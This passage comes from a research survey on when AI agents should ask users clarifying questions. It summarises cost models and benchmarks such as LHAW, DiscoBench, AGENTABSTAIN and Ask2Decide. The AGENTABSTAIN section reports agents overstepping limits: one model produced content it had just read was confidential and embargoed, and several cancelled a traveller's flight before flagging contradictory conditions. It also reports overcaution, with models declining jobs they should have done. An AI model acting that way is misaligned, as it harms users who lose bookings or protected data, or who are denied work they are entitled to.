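An agent can have more need to ask when it has plenty of other work. Suppose an agent arranging a trip doesn't know whether the user needs to check a bag. One search of old bookings has a 50% chance of settling it. Searching costs 0.1. Notifying the user costs 1, as does getting an answer, and so does each period of delay. The user is available half the time.

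| Expected total cost | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work, such as comparing hotels | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first, since half the time this spares the user a question. If it still has hotels to compare, it can do that while the user answers, whereas searching first would delay the comparison. The saving is only 0.05, and the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

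Asking at once is the better plan here only because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If it couldn't withdraw the question, asking at once would cost 4.00. Withdrawing the question saves the user from answering it, but not from the notification, which has already arrived. The model leaves out the case where the user has already read the question and started thinking about it.

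Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask questions. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of other work increased the number of answers the person was expected to give in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents at once has less attention to give each one. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, do this. They also cite an Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents.

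An agent can rank its questions by scoring each one on how urgent its job is and how likely the agent is to find the answer by itself. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on one job at a time always puts the right question first. Their example could describe a trip in which each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for the flight, 1 for the hotel and 0.5 for a dinner reservation. The probability that the missing detail is in the records is 75% for the flight, 10% for the hotel and 0 for the dinner. One search shows whether the detail is there, and the user is always available.

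| Jobs waiting | Total cost if the user answers about the flight first | Total cost if the user answers about the hotel first |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and hotel | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| Flight, hotel and dinner | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only the flight and the hotel need attention, the user should deal with the flight, because delaying the hotel does little harm. Once the dinner needs attention too, answering the question about the flight will probably leave two other jobs waiting. The user should instead answer the question about the hotel while the flight agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the user free for the dinner.

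Calculating the best plan for many jobs takes too long, so Wang and colleagues propose a "pairwise" policy. It finds the exact best plan for each job alone and for each pair of jobs sharing the person, then puts a price on sharing:

price of sharing = cost of the pair with one person between them − cost if each job had its own person

Suppose each period of delay costs 4 for one job and 1 for the other, the person is available half the time, and neither job can proceed without an answer. The less urgent job waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. The policy estimates the total future cost by adding the jobs' separate costs and the costs of these extra waits. In each period, it takes the step with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost.

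On 864 simulated sets of three or four jobs, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was 1.87% above it at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order, but those rules are crude. A version of the policy that ignored the price of sharing was only 1.24% above the lowest possible cost, so most of the saving came from sensibly weighing up searching, asking and working for each job. Accounting for this price matters more in larger sets, and it reduced costs by 12% with 48 jobs.

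Wang and colleagues also had agents running GPT-6.1 Sol choose suppliers in a simplified purchasing task, with a script playing the manager. The policy decided when each agent searched, worked or asked. When searching was expensive, pricing the shared attention saved 11% on average if the manager was rarely available, and nothing if the manager was always available. The 11% comes from only ten sets of jobs, and the saving varied widely among them. The agents never misread a document, so the test measures only the scheduling.

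The model also doesn't let an agent act on a guess and repair the mistake later, or ask the person several questions in one sitting. Both options matter to the wider dispute, but the results give little evidence on whether either would be even more efficient.

### When the answer arrives

In that model, the agent wastes no work while it waits, because it does only work that the answer can't affect. Real agents often carry on with work that the answer will undo. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues described earlier, late information about the goal helped little on one set of tool-use tasks, but for other kinds of information and on other tasks, the benefit fell more slowly with delay. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

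| Task and missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

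Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, while only some steps depend on a particular data source, which the agent may find by exploring.

They claim in their summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The table supports this for data on the tool-use tasks, but in code repair even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none. This may be because a programming agent can often go back and change a file. Some repairs took only one action, so all five delays were the same, which makes late answers look less harmful than they are. Each row covers 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In two rows, an answer at 10% even produced better results than complete instructions did.

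Late answers also waste effort. In a third set of tasks, which involved office work, Gulati and colleagues looked at the actions taken before the answer arrived and counted those that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions. These rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of that exploration may still have been useful. Success rates on these tasks were too low, even with complete instructions, to show a clear effect of timing.

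### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than its users' interruptions did. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. They also let it act without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20%. As they gain experience, people seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

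Claude classified why each stretch of work ended. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% were to change the request.

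These figures don't show whether the questions were worth asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still paying attention when Claude asked a question. The same question would be a bigger interruption an hour into a job, when the user is doing something else.

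Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later analysed about 400,000 sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, which is a reason for agents to ask more about the goal than about the method. However, the analysis recorded who made each decision, not who the user wanted to make it.

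### Choosing the moment

An agent that asks all its questions about preferences before starting can cover them in one interruption, and it learns about the goal while it can still use all of the information. But it can only ask the questions it has thought of, and the user still has to answer each one. This approach works best when the user is hard to interrupt but can answer the questions easily.

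Acting first lets the user review a draft when it suits them, so a correction needn't interrupt anything. The usual comparison between questions and mistakes leaves out this advantage. But the correction also comes late, and on the tool-use tasks, learning the goal near the end was no better than never learning it. A draft should therefore come early and leave most of the work undone.

An agent that asks only when the answer is worth the burden on the user needs to estimate that burden for each situation. The estimate should be low while the user is already talking to the agent and high when other questions are waiting. The agent should also compare asking now with asking later, when the answer may be less useful. The same test applies to working out the goal in dialogue. Five short exchanges in one conversation interrupt the user once, but they may interrupt five times if spread over an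 afternoon.

An agent that plans its learning and its work together can take all this into account. Wang and colleagues' model is a small example. In it, an agent does better by asking early and carrying on with whatever the answer can't change, such as comparing hotels while the user decides about the bag. They also note that people tend to check on their agents in sessions and answer several questions at once, so agents should have their questions ready when a session starts.

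## Whether current agents ask at the right time

To decide whether a question is worth bothering the user with, an agent has to notice that information is missing and be able to tell whether it matters. A fair test has to count both missed gaps and unnecessary questions, because otherwise an agent could do well by asking about everything or by never asking.

Suppose 20 of every 100 flight requests leave out something that matters, and each question subtracts 1 from the agent's score. An agent with imperfect judgement asks a question for 80% of the incomplete requests and 30% of the complete ones. It asks 16 useful questions and 24 unnecessary ones, and fails to ask about 4 incomplete requests.

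| Total loss over 100 requests | A missed gap loses 3 | A missed gap loses 8 | A missed gap loses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 60 | 160 | 600 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Imperfect judgement | 52 | 72 | 160 |
| Perfect judgement | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When a missed gap loses 3, the imperfect agent does little better than one that never asks. When it loses 30, the agent does worse than one that always asks. A designer who knows the stakes are high can therefore compensate for an agent's poor judgement by making it always ask, but for most everyday jobs the agent has to judge when to ask.

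### Deleting part of the request

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a test from long jobs that agents can already do reasonably well when they have complete instructions. The jobs cover tool use, office work and code repair. Each one goes through the same process:

1. A language model divides the request into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context.
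2. It scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how badly the job would suffer without it (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). Pieces with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best ones to remove.
3. The program deletes one or two pieces.
4. Agents attempt the shortened job several times with nobody to ask.

The last step determines how much each gap matters. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway. Leaving the destination out of a flight request would be outcome-critical, while leaving out the airport would be benign in a city that has only one. Pu and colleagues discard deletions that produce a different but complete job, such as shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users". The final set has 285 jobs, of which 121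 have outcome-critical gaps, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

Agents then try the jobs again with a tool that lets them ask a simulated user questions. The user answers those about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. The table gives the share of jobs in which an agent succeeded at least once in three tries, and how often it asked anything.

| | Tool use: runs with a question | No user | With user | Code repair: runs with a question | No user | With user |
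|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | not reported | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0% | 73% | 72% |

The scores without a user are low partly because half the tool-use gaps were included because they made agents fail. The improvement when agents can ask is more informative. Every agent did much better on tool use when it could ask, but none matched its score with complete instructions, which was 100% for three of the five. (A second table in *LHAW* gives Gemini 3 Pro 77% with a user, not 72%.) On the office jobs, asking added only 4 to 7 points.

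Three of the models that asked questions in at least half of their tool-use runs hardly asked any during code repair. An agent can often find missing details by reading the code, so not asking may be reasonable. But GPT-5.2 kept asking and gained 22 points. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, although its score was 17 points lower than with complete instructions. Whether an agent asks seems to depend heavily on the kind of job, even when an answer would help.

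How much asking helped also depended on the kind of information missing. On tool use, asking raised Opus 4.5's success by about 41 points when a constraint was missing and 43 when an input was missing. When context was missing, it succeeded 92% of the time without help, and asking added nothing.

### Telling the agent that questions are costly

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on tool use, but Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs, while GPT-5.2 asked about 480. Pu and colleagues calculate gain per question, the improvement in success divided by the number of questions. It was 0.17 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

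An agent can score well on gain per question by asking only the most obvious questions and skipping others that were also worth asking. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the whole test, 0.24, on office jobs, where it asked in 18% of runs and improved by only 4.8 points. Under the rule from earlier sections, an agent should ask its next question if that question is worth its burden, and an average doesn't show whether it is.

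In another, closer test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 the same tool-use jobs with different notes about the user and measured its average progress through each job.

| What the note said about the user | Questions | Gain in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |

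The agent responded sensibly to the notes, asking less when questions were more of a burden. Pu and colleagues also found that it asked 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was very busy. They take this as a sign that the agent has good intuition about which questions are necessary, but the two cases differ in both the gap and the user, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

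The agent dropped useful questions. With a very busy user, it asked 62 fewer questions than with no note and lost 6.6 points of progress, or 0.11 per question. The questions it still asked gained 0.13 points each. If it had dropped the least useful questions first, the loss should have been much smaller. By contrast, the 80 extra questions it asked a waiting user gained only 0.03 points each. These results come from one model on one set of jobs, so chance may explain part of the pattern, but warning an agent about the user's time seems to make it ask fewer questions without making it much more selective.

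### Searching when it should ask

Gaps can also appear in the middle of a job. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks with 463 ambiguous points. Each task is a chain of facts to look up. At one to three links in the chain, Tao and colleagues either introduced a factual error or replaced the detail that identified the right answer with one that several candidates share, such as an author or a period. Agents that pick the wrong candidate carry the mistake through the rest of the chain. At each link, the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. One clue from the user is enough to settle each ambiguity.

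Tao and colleagues ran 11 models with and without a hint that the request might be ambiguous. They score detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of detected gaps that are real) and recall (the share of real gaps detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of questions that helped the agent move on.

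| No hint / hint | Tasks correct (%) | Detection F1 (%) | Questions per task | Questions that helped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1 / 50.2 | 61.9 / 73.9 | 0.84 / 1.40 | 89.2 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 / 53.1 | 64.5 / 75.6 | 0.81 / 1.40 | 82.2 / 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 / 38.9 | 48.9 / 68.9 | 0.58 / 1.05 | 88.3 / 82.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1 / 15.2 | 39.6 / 52.4 | 0.61 / 1.10 | 60.7 / 66.5 |
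| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3 / 14.6 | 16.0 / 51.8 | 0.07 / 0.42 | 89.5 / 85.1 |

The average task has 2.2 ambiguous points, and without a hint, even the best models asked about fewer than half of them. Across the ten models with complete results, the hint raised detection F1 from 45.3% to 64.9% but accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. One unresolved point is enough to make a task fail, which helps explain why accuracy rose less than detection. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at their highest setting, which may have led them to ask fewer questions, as it did with the smaller models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested.

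The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that, at ambiguous points, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Repeated searching suggests that an agent had run into the ambiguity but didn't think of asking. It may also mean that the point was harder, so these figures don't prove that searching did any harm. Agents most easily detected factual errors, which cause contradictions during the search, and had more trouble when several candidates looked plausible.

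The tasks are mostly in Chinese and their gaps are deliberate, so the rates may differ for ordinary requests. GPT-5.4 scored 27.5% without a hint, but usage filters blocked 37 of its tasks.

### Asking without knowing what is missing

An agent that asks more often may just be more willing to ask, without being better at judging when it needs to. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that can read images on questions about pictures that don't show enough to answer them. For example, an object might be hidden behind blocks. The model chooses from a list with four possible answers, an option to say it doesn't know, and requests such as moving the blocks. If it makes a useful request, it gets a clearer picture and tries again. De Min and colleagues removed any picture that models could often identify at the first attempt, which cut the set from 17,909 to 7,557.

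Models recognised 98.3% of the objects when they were visible, but only 8.2% when blocks hid them and the models first had to ask for the blocks to be moved, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the test, scored 0.0% on the hidden objects and almost never asked. Size didn't help either. The smallest InternVL3 model was right 27.1% of the time over the whole test, and one eight times larger was right 12.7% of the time.

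De Min and colleagues then tested whether the models that made more requests understood what they were requesting. They replaced the useful requests with meaningless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. The model LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna had picked the useful requests 37% of the time, and it picked the meaningless ones 49% of the time. It seems to have been less inclined to say "I don't know" and to have picked other options whether or not they were useful. Hints also increased the number of requests, but average accuracy reached only 25.8%, no better than chance, and in 16% of cases the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns.

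Most of these models are small and old, and choosing from a list isn't the same as thinking of a question. But the check applies to any agent. An agent that asks a user about luggage should do so because luggage affects the booking, and a tester can check whether that is the reason by seeing if it also asks when luggage can't matter.

### The same job with and without a reason to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of jobs. In one job of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other is identical except for a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both jobs correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

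None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the jobs they should do and 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

Of the two leading models, Opus 4.7 held back on 79.0% of the jobs where it should have, but failed to carry out 23.5% of the jobs it should have done. Gemini 3.1 Pro held back on 65.4% and failed to carry out 9.5%. If we treat all the failures to carry out a job as unnecessary caution, each model held back about 56 percentage points more often when it should have than when it shouldn't have. On that assumption, they told the cases apart about equally well, and Opus 4.7 was more cautious. If they asked a question every time they held back, then in the example at the start of this section Gemini 3.1 Pro would do better when a missed gap loses 3 (a total loss of 41 against 47),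 and Opus 4.7 would do better when a missed gap loses 8 (68 against 76).

Both kinds of agent should be more cautious about some actions than others, but the models in this test mostly were not. They refused or asked in 63.0% of the stop cases that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 62.0% of those that only called for a report. Ji and colleagues also found that agents performing software operations were no more cautious when an action could do more damage, which supports their argument that the operating system should enforce confirmation.

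Agents sometimes failed to stop even though they had evidence of a problem. In jobs where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the warning sign. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling, which left the traveller with no flight.

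Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs correct, and a missing tool was the easiest, with 67%. This seems to disagree with DiscoBench, where contradictions were the easiest gaps to detect. The results probably differ because a false description in a search task leads to a dead end, whereas an agent with two conflicting records can pick one and finish the job.

A program generated the jobs, and each model tried each job only once. Refusing earned the same credit as asking, so the test shows whether agents stop but gives little evidence of whether they then ask a good question.

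### Rewarding when to ask and how

Training can improve an agent's judgement, but the result is sensitive to how the rewards are balanced. De Min and colleagues trained two small models on about 27,000 examples, with a larger reward for a correct answer than for a useful request. Both scored higher than all 22 models in the original test, at 37.4% and 38.6%, compared with 34.0% for o4-mini. When the two rewards were equal, the model kept asking for help and accuracy fell to 5.4%.

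CIGAsk, from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. Its main test has questions about financial tables, some of which don't say which year they mean. The reward for how to ask is

0.3 × [log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)]

where a fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities, and limits keep the difference between −0.5 and 2. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the question earns 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33. "Could you provide more context?" earns little, because the user just repeats the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" gets the year.

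The reward for when to ask depends on whether a request is labeled ambiguous or clear. If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least once and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for not asking. The model also earns a reward for the quality of its final answer.

Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn from the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. Answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with the correct answer.

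| | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only how to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Only when to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before this training, a version of the model taught only by example scored 0.581 and never asked. The original model, prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, scored 0.481 and asked about clear requests more often (41.0%) than ambiguous ones (32.9%). The training clearly improved its judgement. But even a selective model can ask mostly unnecessary questions when few requests are ambiguous. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are, so at the rates in the table, roughly 14 of every 100 requests would lead to a useful question and 22 to an unnecessary one.

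The simulated user always cooperates, and the results come from a single training run. Another limit is that the labels mark which requests are ambiguous, and developers rarely know this in advance for real requests.

### A separate model that asks the questions

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* needs no such labels. A small trained model, the clarifier, watches another agent work on retail and airline bookings. After each action, it can ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward is the rise in the probability it gives to the user's true goal, so staying silent gives a reward of zero and a distracting question can give a negative one. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to a specific question, because otherwise the clarifier would learn to ask vague questions.

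| Average over five agents | Jobs completed | Questions per job | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Larger, untrained clarifier | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Trained clarifier | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier asked fewer than half as many questions as the untrained one and did better. It had trained only on retail jobs, but most of the gain came from airline bookings, where success rose by 5.4 points. There were only 50 airline jobs, so the gain there amounts to fewer than three extra successful bookings per agent.

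With Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the five agents, the clarifier helped only when its reward included the subtraction. It then raised average success from 15.4% to 17.8%. Success fell to 12.8% when the reward was simply the probability of the true goal after the reply, and to 13.2% when the reward was another model's score of how good each question looked. A question can look good without getting the agent any new information. With complete instructions from the start, this agent succeeded 18.0% of the time, so nearly all of its remaining failures had a cause other than missing information.

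When the researchers varied how many questions the agent could ask, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that a long exchange clutters the record the agent works from. If so, an unnecessary question can make the agent do the job worse as well as annoy the user.

### Two kinds of doubt

Agents can also be prompted to report their own uncertainty, which needs no training. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because the shop sells many similar ones, or because the user never mentioned a colour. More searching may help with the choice, but only the user can supply the colour, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent rate, at each step, how confident it is in its next action and how incomplete the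 request is. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

Matsnev tested this with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on shopping and household tasks, half of which had a detail removed. On household tasks, the average F1 for asking was 0.68, which was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure and 36% higher than with a single figure that the agent could refer to in later steps.

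Those baselines are low, however. With half the tasks incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The method barely beats that on household tasks and falls well below it on shopping tasks, with an F1 of 0.46. It can distinguish complete from incomplete household tasks to some extent, classifying 68% correctly, but it classified only 49% of shopping tasks correctly, about the same as chance. These figures are averages across models that differ widely. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 classified 72% correctly and GPT-OSS-120B only 21%.

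Reporting more uncertainty may also distract the agent from its job. Across all tests, agents succeeded 28.6% of the time when they reported one uncertainty figure and 27.0% when they reported two. In runs where only the two-figure method failed, Matsnev found that agents wrote at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the next action.

### Noticing, judging and wording

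An agent that fails to ask may not have noticed that information was missing, or may have noticed and thought it unimportant. An agent that does ask may word the question badly or misuse the reply. Designers need to know which of these went wrong, because a reminder to look for missing information won't help an agent that already notices it and carries on without asking.

DiscoBench most clearly separates noticing that a question is needed from wording it well. For most of the models it tested, failing to ask was a much bigger problem than asking badly. Qwen3.6 Max almost never asked, but nine in ten of its questions helped. MiniMax M2.7 had trouble with both. CIGAsk's results also separate the two skills. Removing the reward for when to ask mostly changed how often the model asked, and removing the reward for how to ask mostly made its questions less useful.

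How well an agent judges importance is harder to isolate. *LHAW* is right to start by grading gaps on their effect on the outcome, but an agent that stays silent about a critical gap may not have seen it. *AGENTABSTAIN* shows that the evidence was often available to the agent when it carried on. GPT-5.4 even repeated the warning, so in that case it had noticed the evidence. In the other cases, the agent may have received the evidence without recognising what it meant.

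Bad wording can matter less than it appears to. In *LHAW*, a language model reviewed the runs and found fault with the questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any. Even so, GPT-5.2 gained at least as much from asking as any other model on tool use and code repair. The most common fault across models was combining several questions in one, which also spares the user some interruptions. The reviewer also found that GPT-5.2 misread the user's reply in 30% of its runs with questions, and better wording might not fix that.

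A cleaner test would use the same gap several times, with more help each time. The researcher could ask the agent whether anything is missing, then point out the gap and ask whether it matters, then tell the agent to ask about it, and finally supply the answer. The step at which the agent's performance recovers would show where it goes wrong. The jobs in *LHAW* would suit this test because they already come with the deleted information and a measure of its importance.

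The answer may also change with newer models. The studies that tested the most recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from May and June 2026. Progress among the tested models was uneven. On the pairs in *AGENTABSTAIN*, GPT-5 scored 49.6%, GPT-5.1 fell to 40.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 52.5%. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more often when they should. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 flags its uncertainty more often, but an agent can mention a doubt and still book a flight without asking.

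## How far people's answers can be relied on

In the flight example, the user has answered every question correctly. Real people misread questions, answer in a hurry or aren't sure what they want. If the user's answer is right nine times in ten, an agent that follows it gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 on average instead of 10. Booking the early flight without asking is still worth 7.6, so the answer is worth 1.6 instead of 2.4. An agent that assumes every answer is correct will ask questions it shouldn't. If asking subtracts 2, the agent expects to end up with 8 but gets 7.2 on average, which is less than the 7.6 it would get by booking without asking.

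Each percentage point of reliability adds 0.08 to the value of an answer. An answer that is 70% reliable is worth nothing, because the agent's prior already picks the right flight that often. An answer of "early" agrees with the prior and makes the agent 95% sure, while "cheap" contradicts it and makes the agent only 79% sure. Asking a second question to check a "cheap" is worth about 0.85 if the user's mistakes are independent, but a user who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer twice. Checking an "early" is worth nothing, because a contrary second answer would only cancel the first, and the agent would still book the early flight.

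All five views depend on assumptions about how people answer questions, correct drafts or respond to proposals. Most of the experiments described so far tested those assumptions on simulated users.

### What people leave out

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with a simulated user on the same jobs. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, has a few notes about that day and answers only questions about a specific item, so the agent can't just ask whether there is anything else it should know. If the operator rejects the agent's plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

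In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but the operator's note says 10:00, which changes the best plan. Another note says that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it. Ask2Decide includes many such look-alikes, to test whether agents look for facts that matter. A program measures how much each fact matters by its regret:

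regret = the lowest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for an unworkable one. A fact that makes the outcome worse has no regret if it leaves the best plan unchanged. In a task about blending sweets, the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the profit, but only the maltose price changes the best recipe, so only that price is worth asking about. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely a fact is, so a fact can score high even if the agent had little reason to suspect it.

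Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it. The simulated user left out that fact in only 7% of its replies.

A difference of this size can change whether it is better to book first or ask first. Suppose several flights are on sale, the agent's guess is wrong 30% of the time, and exchanging a ticket subtracts 3. If the user objects without giving a reason, the agent has to ask for one, which subtracts another 1. At the simulated user's rate, booking first subtracts 0.3 × (3 + 0.07) = 0.92 on average, so it beats asking first, which subtracts 1. At the human rate, booking first subtracts 0.3 × (3 + 0.43) = 1.03, so asking first is slightly better.

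In Ask2Decide, the difference had little effect on the final plans. With people, 7.6% were unworkable, compared with 6.1% with the simulated user. Fewer first plans were unworkable with people (32.9% against 48.5%), perhaps because people disclosed slightly more notes per reply. The 43% may not carry over to other settings. Participants worked from notes, and the program could show them that a plan was wrong, so they could reject it without knowing why. A real dispatcher would know the reason more often but might miss the mistake.

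Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build CalOp, a simulated operator that copies how often people do things such as withhold a fact. CalOp's replies were about half as far from people's as the original simulator's were, averaged over 11 measures. They then had four models attempt all 43 tasks with CalOp as the operator.

| | Questions per task | First plans unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Useful facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
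|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models planned far better when they had all the facts, so most of their losses came from missing information. The three that asked regularly learned useful facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than look-alike facts, and the margins of error overlap. On 17 of the larger tasks, they showed no preference for useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Feedback then hid much of the difference between the models. After revisions, the three that asked regularly had losses between 0.42 and 0.45, so a test that scores only the final plan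 is a poor measure of how well an agent asks.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Larger comparisons have used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, and they pushed back less than people did when something went wrong. Only 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found that simulated users almost always give positive feedback,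 while people rarely give any.

Making simulators more realistic isn't simple. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people either.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 shopping tasks, chosen by how often it succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. There were three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded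 in 60% of simulated runs. Chance probably explains some of this, since an agent that fails five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth.

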